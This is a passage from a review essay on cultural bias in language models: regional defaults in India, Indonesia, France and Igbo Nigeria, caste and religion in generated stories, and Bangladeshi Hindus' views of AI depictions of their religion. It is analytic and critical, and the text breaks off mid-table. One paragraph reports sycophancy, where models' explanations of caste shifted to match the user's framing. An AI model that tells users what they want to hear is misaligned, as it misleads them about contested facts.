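The regions are themselves diverse. Madhusudan and colleagues include eight states and territories in the South but had only one panel of five people for the region, so at least three of the eight had no long-term resident on the panel. Jallikattu is a custom of one southern state, Tamil Nadu. Using it as the answer for South India treats Tamil Nadu as the default for Kerala and Karnataka, just as a model may treat the North as the default for India. A few of the regional answers mention religion. The southern answer on how to greet a religious leader, for example, gives separate greetings for Christians and Muslims. But the researchers compared answers only by region, and they say future work should also account for religion and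 caste.

Indica gives moderate evidence that models default to the customs of northern and central India. It gives much weaker evidence about how strongly they do so, because the estimate depends on the baseline, the choice of questions and the answers of a few people.

### The Hindi explanation

Madhusudan and colleagues offer three reasons for the lean, all connected with Hindi, the main language of the northern and central states. First, Hindi has more text online. They cite Kakwani and colleagues, who found billions of Hindi tokens (words or pieces of words) in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and 10 to 100 times less in languages such as Assamese, Odia and Kannada. Second, tokenisation may widen the gap, because words in less common languages tend to break into more fragments, each less meaningful, which makes it harder for a model to learn from the little text available. Third,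 Hindi-language media and Bollywood films dominate the picture of India at home and abroad.

The study did not test any of these explanations, and some of its results fit them poorly. If a shortage of text in southern and eastern languages were the main cause, models should do noticeably worse when a question names the South or the East, but they did about as well there as elsewhere. The South also came closer to its expected share than the East or the West did, which is odd because its main languages belong to a different family from Hindi. Bollywood is an awkward example because the industry is based in Mumbai, in the west of the country. Its films may still spread northern customs, but that would need separate evidence.

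The questions were also in English. Models may have learned much about Indian customs from English text, and the figures for Hindi don't show which regions that text describes. Hindi has more text than Kannada, but that doesn't mean models handle it well. NDTV's *As Festive Shoppers Turn To AI, Hindi Queries Face A Hidden Accuracy Gap* (2026) reports a Stanford test of six chatbots on current news in six language regions. Hindi came last, with 79.3% accuracy, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site when answering in Hindi. The test bears only indirectly on what models learn in training, because the chatbots mainly failed to find the right web pages and all the queries came from servers in the United States.

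Asking in a region's own language is a more direct way to test whether language matters. *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025), a study of Indian subcultures, had native speakers translate case studies into regional languages, such as Marathi for Maharashtra, partly to test whether models capture local customs better in the local language. The study attributes the resulting gap in performance to a shortage of good training text in regional languages. But translating a prompt doesn't change the model's training data. To show that the predominance of Hindi text causes the lean towards northern and central India, researchers would have to compare models trained on different mixtures of Indian text.

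## Regional culture in Indonesia, France and Igbo Nigeria

Researchers have also built tests of regional knowledge for Indonesia, France and the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. A model can fail such a test because it lacks information about a region's custom, or because it answers with a better-known region's custom as if the whole country shared it. Only the second kind of failure is evidence that the model treats one group as the country's default. The Indian test looked for such a default by naming only the country.

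### Eleven Indonesian provinces

Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) hired 22 people, two from each of eleven Indonesian provinces, to write the questions in the *IndoCulture* benchmark. Each writer had lived in their province for at least ten years. The questions cover 12 topics, including food, weddings, death and farming, and each has an opening sentence and three ways to continue it. In one, Mrs Gabe of North Sumatra wants to buy cloth for her daughter-in-law, and the options are koffo, ulos and lantung. Ulos is the cloth of the province's Batak people, while the other two come from elsewhere in Indonesia. The writers made the wrong options plausible, and some would be right in another province.

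Koto and colleagues report that local people answered every question correctly, which follows from how they built the test. Each writer answered the questions of the other writer from the same province, looking things up if necessary, and the researchers discarded any that the second writer got wrong. This and further editing left 2,429 of the original 3,162 questions. The perfect score therefore shows that the answers are clear to people who know the province, but it doesn't show that a typical resident would know them all.

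Naming the province helped the larger models. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 69.1% with no location to 71.8% when the prompt mentioned Indonesia and 75.9% when it named the province. The corresponding figures for Meta's largest Llama 3 model were 68.5%, 69.3% and 73.3%. Many smaller models hardly improved, and several did no better than guessing (33.3%). The gains may understate how much the location matters, because some opening sentences already reveal it, such as one that mentions Acehnese wedding clothes.

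About three-quarters of the questions concern customs specific to one province. With the province named, the two models scored as follows on those questions.

| Province | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bali | 89.4% | 86.7% |
| West Java | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Aceh | 73.6% | 68.4% |
| North Sumatra | 73.2% | 67.5% |
| Central Java | 72.9% | 67.1% |
| Papua | 71.3% | 73.1% |
| South Sulawesi | 70.6% | 66.9% |
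| East Nusa Tenggara | 68.0% | 61.3% |
| South Borneo | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| West Sumatra | 63.7% | 64.6% |
| East Java | 63.4% | 57.4% |

Merak, a smaller Indonesian model, also scored lowest on East Java, at 37.6%. About 160 of these questions concern East Java, so scores for the province have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The order of the middle provinces is therefore unreliable, but Bali's lead over East Java is too large to be chance. GPT-4 scored 87.0% on customs that East Java shares with other provinces, so its difficulty was mainly with local customs.

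The provinces got different sets of questions, each written by two people. East Java's questions were the longest, averaging 46 words, compared with 28 for Aceh. Some of the gap between provinces may come from differences between the writers.

### Newer models on the Indonesian questions

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now old models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* (Kartiyasa, Cao and Li, 2026) reports results on the same test for newer models built for Southeast Asian languages. The best of them, a version of Sailor2, scored 75.4% unaided, about the same as GPT-4, and 81.4% when given passages from Indonesian Wikipedia and local journals.

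Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *No Shortcuts to Culture*, made the province-specific questions harder by replacing the province's name with a clue. For example, one question has Mrs Gabe shopping in the region where people perform the Tor-tor dance at important ceremonies. In Indonesian, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.0% and GPT-5 scored 81.4%, while three Indonesian university graduates averaged 70.0%. Stronger models have since replaced these two.

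The graduates averaged 84% on questions about Bali, West Java and Central Java, but 65% on provinces far from the country's economic and political centres, such as Papua and Aceh. The leading models scored 86% and 77%, a gap about half as large as the graduates'. A model can answer questions about Papua less accurately than Papuans do and still answer them more accurately than most other Indonesians.

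The exact scores are less certain than they look. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the new questions and helped check them, which may have given it an advantage. Human reviewers rejected about 22% of a sample of questions that had passed the automatic filter, though the researchers made further corrections afterwards.

Permadi and colleagues also list eight questions on which three leading models all chose the same wrong answer. On some of these, the models seem to have defaulted to the majority's customs. Asked what a family in North Sumatra does after a burial, the models chose seven nights of prayer at home, a Muslim custom. The right answer was to scatter flowers on the grave, as Batak Christians do. Asked about a marriage proposal in West Sumatra, they answered that the groom's family gives money to the bride, although by local custom her family gives it to him.

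Language models can also flatten differences within a province. On a question about weddings in the style of Koto Gadang, a community in West Sumatra, the models chose the province's famous headdress instead of the cloth covering that people wear in Koto Gadang.

But not every error leaned towards the majority. Models answered that Papuans share a slaughtered pig with relatives and neighbours, when the right answer was that they sell it by the kilogram at market. Permadi and colleagues attribute this to a stereotype that traditional communities share everything. The eight questions are selected examples, so they show that models sometimes substitute a better-known custom, but not how often.

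### Thirteen French regions

France has far fewer such ethnic and religious divisions, but small models still answer questions about some of its regions more accurately than others. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers the 13 regions of metropolitan France with a benchmark that now has 3,132 questions on 12 themes. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from French documents the researchers had selected. Two volunteers checked a quarter of the questions, and Claude Opus 5 screened the rest.

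One question asks which territory, annexed in 1768, kept Italian in its notaries' records until the mid-19th century. The answer is Corsica, and the wrong options are Savoy, the County of Nice and Lorraine. Models can also choose "I don't know", which counts as wrong.

Almeida Carneiro and colleagues tested 32 freely downloadable models. The models are small by current standards, with 1 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The results below are averages of the 32 models' published scores.

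| Region | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Île-de-France (Paris) | 324 | 63.5% |
| Corsica | 107 | 60.2% |
| Grand Est | 246 | 59.2% |
| Brittany | 200 | 57.3% |
| Hauts-de-France | 190 | 57.3% |
| Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes | 327 | 54.5% |
| Bourgogne-Franche-Comté | 329 | 54.4% |
| Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur | 331 | 54.3% |
| Normandy | 204 | 53.1% |
| Nouvelle-Aquitaine | 240 | 53.1% |
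| Pays de la Loire | 144 | 52.8% |
| Occitanie | 212 | 51.9% |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 137 | 51.7% |

The models scored 68.0% on questions about France as a whole, higher than on those about any region. By theme, they did best on institutions and governance. They did worst on demography, planning, history and heritage, and farming. Luciole-23B, a French model and the best of the 32, scored 86.4% on institutions but 64.2% on demography. The published results count only right answers, so they don't show which regions the models confuse.

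Almeida Carneiro and colleagues attribute the differences between regions to how well the models' training text covers each one, because the regions ranked in a similar order for French, European and general multilingual models. But all the models answered the same questions, so harder questions about a region would have lowered its score in all three groups. No people took the test, so there is no independent measure of difficulty.

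The mix of themes explains only about 3 of the 16 points between Luciole-23B's scores for Île-de-France (81.2%) and Centre-Val de Loire (65.0%). Centre-Val de Loire has proportionally more questions on demography and fewer on institutions. If the model had scored its average on each theme, it would have got 76.7% for Île-de-France and 73.9% for Centre-Val de Loire. The rest of the gap could reflect the model's knowledge of each region or the difficulty of the questions within each theme.

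Larger models did much better. Two versions of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 85% to 87%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached about 95%. Gemini may have had an advantage because an earlier model in the same family wrote the questions. Even so, 95% accuracy leaves little room for large gaps between regions.

### Two Igbo states

About 30 million people speak Igbo, mostly in southern Nigeria. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about Igbo family life, food, festivals, funerals, proverbs and manners for *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* One question is about a proverb on sharing. The proverb means that resources go first to the extended family and then to the nuclear family. One wrong answer, which the researchers label a "Western default", is that resources are divided into equal individual portions.

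Eight models answered with no persona and then with ten personas, each pairing one of five roles, such as a married woman or a professor, with one of two Igbo states, Imo or Ebonyi. Standard Igbo is closely linked to Imo, which is well represented online, while Ebonyi has a less documented dialect. The prompt's instructions were to answer based on Igbo life as people in the named state understand it.

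The models' accuracy differed by only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points between the states of Imo and Ebonyi. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 93.5% when answering as people from Imo and 93.2% when answering as people from Ebonyi. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models treat the state names as empty labels.

The design can't support that conclusion. The same option is correct for both states, and question writers had instructions to avoid regional variation that would make more than one answer valid. A model with complete information about both states would score 100% for each and also show no gap. Seven of the eight models answered at least 96% of the English questions correctly, which left little room for a difference. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may be the wrong tool for finding differences between the states.

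Written answers might reveal more, but the researchers collected them only without personas. They do show that a model can score well on multiple-choice questions and still explain its answers badly. On 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but an Igbo linguist judged only 2.3% of its written explanations fully correct. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%. Only one person marked the explanations, but Koto and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in GPT-4, which often chose the right answer about Indonesia and then explained it wrongly.

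### Which designs can detect a default region

All three benchmarks can show gaps in a model's knowledge, but none measures how often a model presents one region's culture as the whole country's. IndoCulture comes closest. Researchers could label each wrong option with the provinces where it would be right, ask the questions with only "Indonesia" in the prompt, and count how often models choose each province's customs. The published accuracy scores can't show this, because an answer that fits another province is marked wrong even when the prompt doesn't say which province is meant.

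CARTE could provide some evidence of flattening through questions whose answer is a place. If models chose Paris or Île-de-France too often when they were wrong, that would suggest they default to the capital region. But many of CARTE's questions test facts that have little to do with flattening. For example, a model may not know that plastics was the dominant industry among mid-sized firms around the town of Oyonnax in 2011, but that doesn't show that it portrays the French as all alike.

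The Igbo benchmark already labels its wrong options, which include Western defaults, Yoruba or Hausa customs, and generalisations about Africa. Counting the models' errors by label could therefore show whether the models replace Igbo customs with those of other Nigerian groups. To test whether models default to the customs of one Igbo area, researchers would need questions about customs that differ between Imo and Ebonyi.

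### Wealth and online presence

None of the three studies tested whether a region's wealth or online presence predicts how accurate models are about it. Koto and colleagues suggest that more text exists about West Java because it is close to Jakarta, and about Bali because of tourism. East Java fits this explanation poorly. It is Indonesia's second most populous province and contains its second-largest city, Surabaya, yet it scored lowest, below Papua, which is much poorer and more remote.

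The French results don't follow wealth closely either. Île-de-France, the richest region, came first. But Corsica and Hauts-de-France, which have some of the highest poverty rates in metropolitan France, came ahead of Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, the second-largest regional economy. Corsica and Bali are both islands with a strong identity and many tourists, so fame may matter more than income. Wealth could still matter for other tasks, such as ranking city neighbourhoods.

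A proper test would compare the amount of text about each region with accuracy on equally difficult questions. Even in that test, with only 13 regions, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The best available evidence is the 9-point gap that Permadi and colleagues found between the better-known Indonesian provinces and the remote ones. But these groups differ in fame, wealth and distance from the capital, so the gap doesn't show which of them matters.

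## Caste and religion in stories about Indian families

Caste and religion divide people within every region of India, so a model that described each region's customs accurately could still leave out many of the people who live there. Researchers can test for this by asking a model for the same kind of story hundreds of times and counting how often families of each caste and religion appear.

Caste is a hereditary ranking that still shapes whom most Indians marry and has long shaped what work they do. Hindu tradition ranks Brahmins (priests) highest, followed by Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers), and each contains many smaller castes. Dalits, whom others long treated as "untouchable", fall outside and below all four groups. The government uses different categories for affirmative action. Scheduled Castes (SC) are mainly Dalit communities, Scheduled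 Tribes (ST) are indigenous communities outside the caste system, and Other Backward Classes (OBC) are disadvantaged castes in the middle. Everyone else is in the General category, which includes the highest-status castes.

### Who appears in 7,200 stories

Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 7,200 stories of about 500 words. Each was about a birth, wedding or death ritual in Rajasthan, Odisha, Tamil Nadu or Uttar Pradesh. One prompt asked for a story without showing the model its earlier ones. Two others showed it the stories it had already written and asked for "another story" or "a different story". The researchers collected 100 stories for each combination of event, state and prompt, then repeated this with an added request to mention the main participants' caste where relevant.

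The researchers coded all the stories by hand. For religion, they looked for details such as deities, texts and places of worship. A story in which a grandfather reads from the Vedas at a baby's first-food ceremony counted as Hindu, for example. About 8% of stories had no clear religion, and they generally left these out. For caste, they looked up each caste name in government lists.

The table gives each group's percentage of the state's population, followed by its percentage of the stories generated with the plain prompt, averaged over births, weddings and deaths.

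| State | Hindu | Muslim | General | OBC | SC | ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 88 → 100 | 9 → 0 | 27 → 75 | 42 → 12 | 18 → 4 | 13 → 5 |
| Odisha | 94 → 93 | 2 → 0 | 15 → 47 | 46 → 31 | 17 → 11 | 22 → 9 |
| Tamil Nadu | 87 → 100 | 6 → 0 | 5 → 45 | 70 → 50 | 24 → 5 | 1 → 0 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 → 99 | 19 → 1 | 20 → 79 | 50 → 14 | 20 → 6 | 1 → 0 |

Very few of the stories were about Muslim families. In Uttar Pradesh, 300 stories would include more than 50 Muslim families if they matched the population, but only about two appeared. General castes were heavily overrepresented, and in Tamil Nadu their share of the stories was about nine times their share of the population.

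Seth and colleagues write that Hindus were significantly over-represented in all four states for all three events, but their own figures show that 83% of the death stories in Odisha were Hindu, below the Hindu share of the population. The other 17% fell into a mixed category covering tribal religions, Christianity, Sikhism, Buddhism and Jainism.

The population figures for caste are less reliable than those for religion. The shares for Uttar Pradesh add up to 91%, and India's 2011 census counted Scheduled Castes and Tribes but not Other Backward Classes (OBC), so the split between OBC and General must come from another source. Even if the missing 9% all belonged to General castes, they would make up 29% of the state's population, compared with 79% of the stories. The caste results also come only from prompts that mentioned caste, so they don't show how often the model would mention it without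 such a prompt.

### Asking for another story, or a different one

Both diversity prompts changed the mix of castes, but not in a consistent direction. The next table shows the percentage of stories about General castes for births, deaths and weddings, in that order.

| State | Population | Plain | "Another" | "Different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 27 | 70, 78, 78 | 16, 7, 23 | 27, 12, 24 |
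| Odisha | 15 | 50, 39, 51 | 11, 9, 15 | 27, 3, 18 |
| Tamil Nadu | 5 | 52, 28, 54 | 12, 12, 29 | 27, 16, 30 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 76, 77, 84 | 73, 23, 39 | 65, 23, 42 |

Asking the model for a different birth story in Rajasthan brought the representation of General castes exactly to their population share. In Uttar Pradesh, the same request left them at more than three times their share. In several other cases the model overcorrected, leaving General castes under-represented.

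The religious makeup of the stories barely changed outside Odisha. Muslims averaged about 1% across all nine sets of stories from Uttar Pradesh. In Odisha, the Hindu share of death stories fell from 83% to 46% when the prompt asked for another story and to 3% when it asked for a different one. None of the other death stories were Muslim, and many of the non-Hindu stories from Odisha were explicitly about tribal rituals.

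Odisha's tribes gained little from this, because the stories tended to call people "tribal" without naming a tribe. GPT-4 Turbo also made up castes, such as the "Dashkumar" of Uttar Pradesh. It did so 18.2% of the time for Odisha, compared with 2.4% to 4.9% for the other states. Seth and colleagues suspect that the model often swapped identity labels in a standard story instead of writing about a particular community.

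Because the model could see its earlier stories, a few tribal funerals near the start of a set of 100 could have influenced every story after them, and a second run might produce quite different percentages. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the word "different" from the effect of showing the model its previous work.

### Too many inter-caste weddings

Seth and colleagues found far too many marriages between castes in the stories, though they had expected too few because many Indian families still oppose such marriages. They counted a marriage as inter-caste only if it crossed the lines between General, OBC and SC, to match the available data on real marriages, and they left out Scheduled Tribes.

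One explanation they offer is that the model picks the bride's caste and the groom's caste independently. If the three groups have shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, random pairing produces inter-caste couples at a rate of p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃). With population shares, they got rates of 44% to 63%, which fit the diversity prompts fairly well but the plain prompt badly. The caste shares in the wedding stories are a better choice, because those are the castes the model was pairing. The "random" columns below use these story shares, and all figures are again percentages.

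| State | Real marriages | Plain prompt | Random | "Different" prompt | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 2 | 16 | 19 | 59 | 56 |
| Odisha | 14 | 45 | 53 | 54 | 54 |
| Tamil Nadu | 3 | 39 | 51 | 48 | 45 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 9 | 18 | 25 | 65 | 62 |

The fit is close, especially for the prompt that asked for a different story. GPT-4 Turbo seems to have paired people with little regard for caste, although marriage within castes is one of the main ways the caste system persists.

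Chance may not be the full explanation, though. Words such as "barriers" and "acceptance" were prominent in the more varied wedding stories, so some of them were evidently about couples who defy convention. Prompting for the couple's castes may make that plot more likely.

The same model that filled its stories with high-status Hindu families also portrayed Indian marriage as much more liberal than it is, so the distortion doesn't follow a conservative stereotype.

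### The winner-take-all conjecture

There is plenty of digitised text about Indian Muslims, including on Wikipedia, so Seth and colleagues doubt that a lack of data explains why Muslims are missing from the stories. They conjecture a "winner-take-all" effect, in which a group with even a slight advantage in the training text dominates the output.

Suppose that 80% of the families in a model's training text are Hindu and 20% are Muslim. If the model in effect squares these shares and rescales them to add up to 100%, about 94% of the families in its stories would be Hindu and 6% would be Muslim. If it cubes them instead, the shares would be about 98% and 2%. With cubing, raising the Muslim share of the training text from 20% to 30% would raise the Muslim share of the stories only from about 2% to 7%.

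This illustrates a possible mechanism, which the study did not observe. The researchers could not see the training text or the model's internal probabilities, and a model that matched the proportions in its training text would produce the same stories if that text was already 98% Hindu. They used the default temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so any sharpening must have happened earlier, perhaps in post-training.

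Mild sharpening also can't turn a slight majority into a near-total one. Squaring the probabilities in a 55/45 split and rescaling them to sum to one gives only 60/40, and reaching 95/5 would require raising them to roughly the fifteenth power.

The caste results are harder to explain this way. Seth and colleagues describe General castes as part of the social majority, but they are a minority in all four states. Squaring Tamil Nadu's population shares would make about 89% of its stories about OBC families, but 45% were about General castes. Sharpening could have enlarged the General castes' lead only if they were already heavily overrepresented in the training text. To test the conjecture, researchers would need a model with public training data, so they could count the families in the text and compare them with those in the stories.

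### What newer audits found

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and none of the main caste audits published in 2026 repeats the comparison between stories and population shares. Whether current models would write about the same kinds of families is therefore unknown.

Zaveri and Shah (2025), in *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, came closest, but they also used old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked for 50 made-up names of Indians in each of 128 occupational groups and inferred caste from the surnames. Scheduled Castes made up no more than 4% of the names in any of nine broad occupational divisions, and Scheduled Tribes no more than 1%. They put the two groups' real shares of the workforce at 17.9% and 15.8%. The figure for tribes looks high, since tribes made up under 9% of the population in 2011, but they were clearly under-represented by either figure.

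When the prompt named a district, GPT-4's shares rose to 12.6% and 11.3%. But they hardly varied across India's 641 districts, while the real shares vary widely. Asking for names from all castes also helped, but the added names tended to go to jobs that need less education. This may be partly accurate, because workers from these groups are more common in such jobs.

Newer models can recognise Muslim names well enough. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) used Gemini to sort a sample of names from Indian voter rolls by religion, and the resulting Hindu and Muslim shares were within half a percentage point of the census. Recognising a name is a different task from choosing one for a character, but the result makes it unlikely that models leave Muslims out of stories because they lack knowledge of Muslim names. Caste was harder to infer, with an accuracy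 of 74.0% for names from Bihar and 57.0% for village heads in Rajasthan, so audits that rely on surnames to identify caste may be unreliable.

Generated images show a similar Hindu default. For *Beyond Categories of Caste*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,536 images of named people in activities such as eating, working, studying and praying. Hindu deities appeared in the background of some homes, schools and workplaces, although the prompts had not mentioned religion. When asked to show people in their neighbourhood, the model drew a woman with an upper-caste name smiling on a clean street and a person with a lower-caste name sweeping a dirty one. The researchers interpreted selected images closely and did not count how often each pattern occurred.

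The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a small audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. Gemini removed the word "Dalit" when asked to polish an email from "a Dalit researcher". Claude kept the word for a physician in one run but deleted it from another person's biography. These deletions are erasure in a strict sense, because the models removed an identity given in the original text. The paper gives no frequency for them.

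*Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), an audit of matchmaking by language models, seems at first to contradict the stories full of inter-caste weddings. It took 200 real profiles from an Indian matrimonial site, varied only caste and income, and had five models rate each person as a match from 1 to 10. The models answered as a 25-year-old of a stated caste who is "open to love but comes from a traditional family".

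GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 rated matches within a caste clearly higher than matches between castes, and ratings generally fell as the distance between castes grew. On social acceptance, GPT-5-nano rated a Dalit bride for a Brahmin man 3.3 points below an otherwise identical Brahmin bride. Moving a bride from the highest income bracket to the lowest reduced her rating by only about 0.3 points. Two much smaller models, from the Qwen and BharatGPT families, did not consistently rate same-caste matches higher, though they also rated Dalits lower for social acceptance.

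A low rating for social acceptance may be a fair prediction of what a traditional family would think. Only about 5% of Indian marriages cross caste lines, according to a 2012 survey that Naik and colleagues cite. A single model could plausibly produce both results, because the prompt, unlike a request for a wedding story, calls for taking caste prejudice into account.

Telling Llama 4 to ignore caste and avoid prejudice reduced its rating gap between same-caste and inter-caste matches from 1.61 to 1.08 points for male raters. The prompt still included the "traditional family" wording, so the remaining gap could come from the model's own bias or from following the rest of the prompt.

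Bias also differs a good deal between recent models. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests models with questions that hint at people's identity without stating it. Open-weight models (those that anyone can download) showed more bias on caste than on any other trait, with an average score of 0.60, where 0 means no bias. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. These scores measure stereotyped answers to questions and don't show who would appear in a story.

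### Should stories match the census?

Comparing stories with census shares makes sense only across many stories, because any single story has to be about a particular family. If a million people ask a model for a story about a birth in Uttar Pradesh, the results add up to a picture of the state. If the stories matched the state's population, someone who asked for ten would have an 88% chance of getting at least one about a Muslim family. At GPT-4 Turbo's rate of 1%, the chance is about 10%.

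Making stories strictly proportional to the population would hide small groups. A group with 1% of the population would be missing from a set of 100 stories about 37% of the time. Inter-caste weddings would also nearly disappear from stories set in Rajasthan, where they make up 2% of marriages, even though a marriage that both families oppose makes a better plot than one they accept.

Giving every group an equal share of the stories, like the baseline that Madhusudan and colleagues used for India's regions, would keep small groups visible but exaggerate their size. In Tamil Nadu, for example, a quarter of the families would be tribal, instead of 1%. The choice of standard makes little difference to the main caste finding, however. Under the plain prompt, between 28% and 84% of the stories in each set were about General-caste families, more than either their population share or an equal quarter.

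Neither standard measures how a story portrays people. The audit from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate describes two successful women entrepreneurs that Gemini invented. The one with a Dalit surname makes sustainable packaging and creates opportunities for marginalised women, while the one with an upper-caste surname runs a health-technology company backed by venture capital. A count would show one successful woman from each group and reveal no problem. Singh and colleagues object to counting categories for this reason and argue that caste works through relations between people, such as who leads a prayer and who sits to the side.

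Another possible standard is accuracy on request, so that someone who asks for a Muslim wedding gets a convincing one. Seth and colleagues reply that minorities should appear without users asking for them. That is reasonable for large groups, and census shares help show when one of them is missing from hundreds of stories. But a model could pass that check with invented castes and nameless tribes, so the details need checking too, preferably by people from the communities described.

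## Hindus in Bangladesh on what AI says of their religion

Nearly all the families in GPT-4 Turbo's stories about India were Hindu, but that count doesn't show which kind of Hinduism the model portrays. In Bangladesh, Hindus are a minority of about 13.1 million, or 8% of the population, according to the 2022 census. People elsewhere usually encounter Hinduism in its Indian forms, because Hindus make up about four-fifths of India's much larger population.

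For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026), Das, Kundu and colleagues asked 15 practising Bangladeshi Hindus about AI-generated text, images and videos of their religion. The researchers are Bengalis from Bangladesh and India, three born into Hindu communities and two into Muslim ones. They used their own social networks, Facebook groups about Hinduism, community visits and referrals to look for people with some exposure to generative AI. The ten men and five women were aged 25 to 63 and differed in caste, education, occupation and knowledge of scripture.

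The study ran from June 2024 to April 2026. The researchers interviewed participants over Zoom, in Bengali or English, for 40 minutes on average. They asked about deities, scriptures and rituals, then about how AI portrays them, and requested examples of the outputs participants mentioned. They labelled recurring topics in the transcripts, such as authority and authenticity, and revised the labels as they compared interviews.

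### What participants found useful

A 52-year-old woman with little knowledge of scripture asks chatbots for verses relevant to office stress, family expectations and decisions. She described the chatbots as a bridge for people who, like her, did not grow up studying the texts.

One 31-year-old man may not touch certain scriptures under caste rules because he isn't a Brahmin, and he sometimes worries about whether he is ritually clean enough to handle a holy book. He can use a chatbot to find out what a text contains without touching it, and to ask questions without feeling judged. He called this a loophole. He wasn't sure how accurate the answers were, but he valued being able to ask.

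AI-generated images helped too. A 29-year-old man explained that some meditation requires a clear mental picture of a chosen god, whom devotees should imagine in their own way. Few people can paint or sculpt, so image generators let more devotees make a picture that matches what they imagine. A 48-year-old woman said AI-illustrated videos made stories from scripture easier to remember.

### An Indian default

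The complaints often came from the same people. A 33-year-old man asked an AI system to draw members of different castes and got a man in a turban. He had never seen a Brahmin in Bangladesh wear one. He also mentioned fish, apparently because the system portrayed Brahmins as not eating it. Das and colleagues trace both details to North Indian expectations of Hindu life.

By his account, his request didn't name Bangladesh. India's 2011 census counted about 966 million Hindus, over 70 times as many as live in Bangladesh, so an Indian Brahmin was the more likely guess. But that doesn't justify the vegetarian diet, because Pew found that few Hindus in eastern India, which includes West Bengal, are vegetarian. The diet seems to be wrong for Hindus in both West Bengal and Bangladesh.

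Population size does not excuse a wrong answer to a specific question. The woman who looks up verses asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, and got an answer about the god Rama. The similar names may have caused the mix-up, but the answer still replaced a figure who matters to Bengali Hindus with one whom Hindus everywhere know.

Some of the complaints about images have little to do with region. The man who wanted pictures for meditation was upset by a pale, almost European Rama, since the *Ramayana* describes the god as dark. He also found that AI usually makes the monkey god Hanuman look angry, though the texts also portray him as wise and compassionate. Others objected to sexualised images of goddesses, whom Hindus often address as mother, and to images that made Tantra, a group of ritual traditions within Hinduism, look like black magic. The pale Rama suggests a Western bias,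 while the angry Hanuman is closer to flattening, because it reduces him to one dramatic trait.

### Caste without the hierarchy

The man who got the turban had also asked about caste, and the model answered that it rests on people's qualities and duties. This is a real religious interpretation, but he said that people in Bangladesh don't experience caste that way. Das and colleagues note that the answer left out things such as inherited status and exclusion. This differs from the generated stories about Indian families, which mostly left out lower-caste people themselves.

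Some participants found that the explanation of caste changed with the wording of the question, and that a different prompt could lead the model to assume caste is fixed at birth. Das and colleagues link this to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with the user. Someone who believes caste is based on merit and someone who believes it is based on birth could then both conclude that scripture supports their view.

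### Several schools of thought, one answer

Hindus disagree about whether God has a form and whether the self is separate from God. A 35-year-old man said that AI systems mostly present gods as human-like characters in stories and treat the worshipper and the divine as clearly distinct. They rarely gave him the Advaita school's view that the self and a formless ultimate reality are one. He thought someone who relied on these answers might conclude that Hinduism is simply the worship of many gods.

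A 27-year-old woman made a similar point about translation. A Sanskrit word can have several layers of meaning, but AI tends to pick one and present it as definitive.

The man suspected that AI repeats whatever is popular. If he is right, the devotional answer is the most common one, but giving only that answer still flattens the religion. The devotional answer isn't necessarily foreign to Bangladesh, because Bengal has its own strong devotional tradition, associated with the saint Chaitanya. A model could therefore describe many Bangladeshi Hindus' beliefs quite well while getting their dress and food wrong.

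Researchers could test his impression by counting how often models favour each tradition. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) did this for the four main schools of Sunni Islamic law. It gave 26 models 800 questions with four valid answers, one from each school, so a model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this even split. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali school's answer 35.6% of the time, and Arabic-language models leaned moderately towards the Hanafi school.

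After correcting for the number of models tested, Abdelaal and colleagues found a statistically significant preference only in Claude Opus 4.5 (chi-square 16.06). This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, since a 35.6% share of 800 answers gives a chi-square of at least 48. It is therefore unclear how many models have a real preference, but the models did not all favour the same school. A Hindu version of the test might also find the devotional lean in only some models.

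### Interpretive alignment

AI alignment usually means making systems act in line with people's intentions or values. Das and colleagues argue that a system can't simply align with Hindus as a group, because Hindus disagree about what their religion teaches. They propose "interpretive alignment" instead. Such a system would tell users when a question is contested, name the tradition behind an answer and offer several readings where appropriate. It would also distinguish between scripture, commentary, popular belief and present-day practice, and suggest asking a scholar or community elder when that would be better.

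Hindu thinkers disagree about whether the soul is the same as God. *Darshana Graph* (2026), a collection of commentaries on Indian philosophy, includes Shankara, Ramanuja and Madhva, who drew different conclusions from the same texts. Chaitanya's followers in Bengal have a fourth answer.

| Tradition | Is the soul the same as God? |
|---|---|
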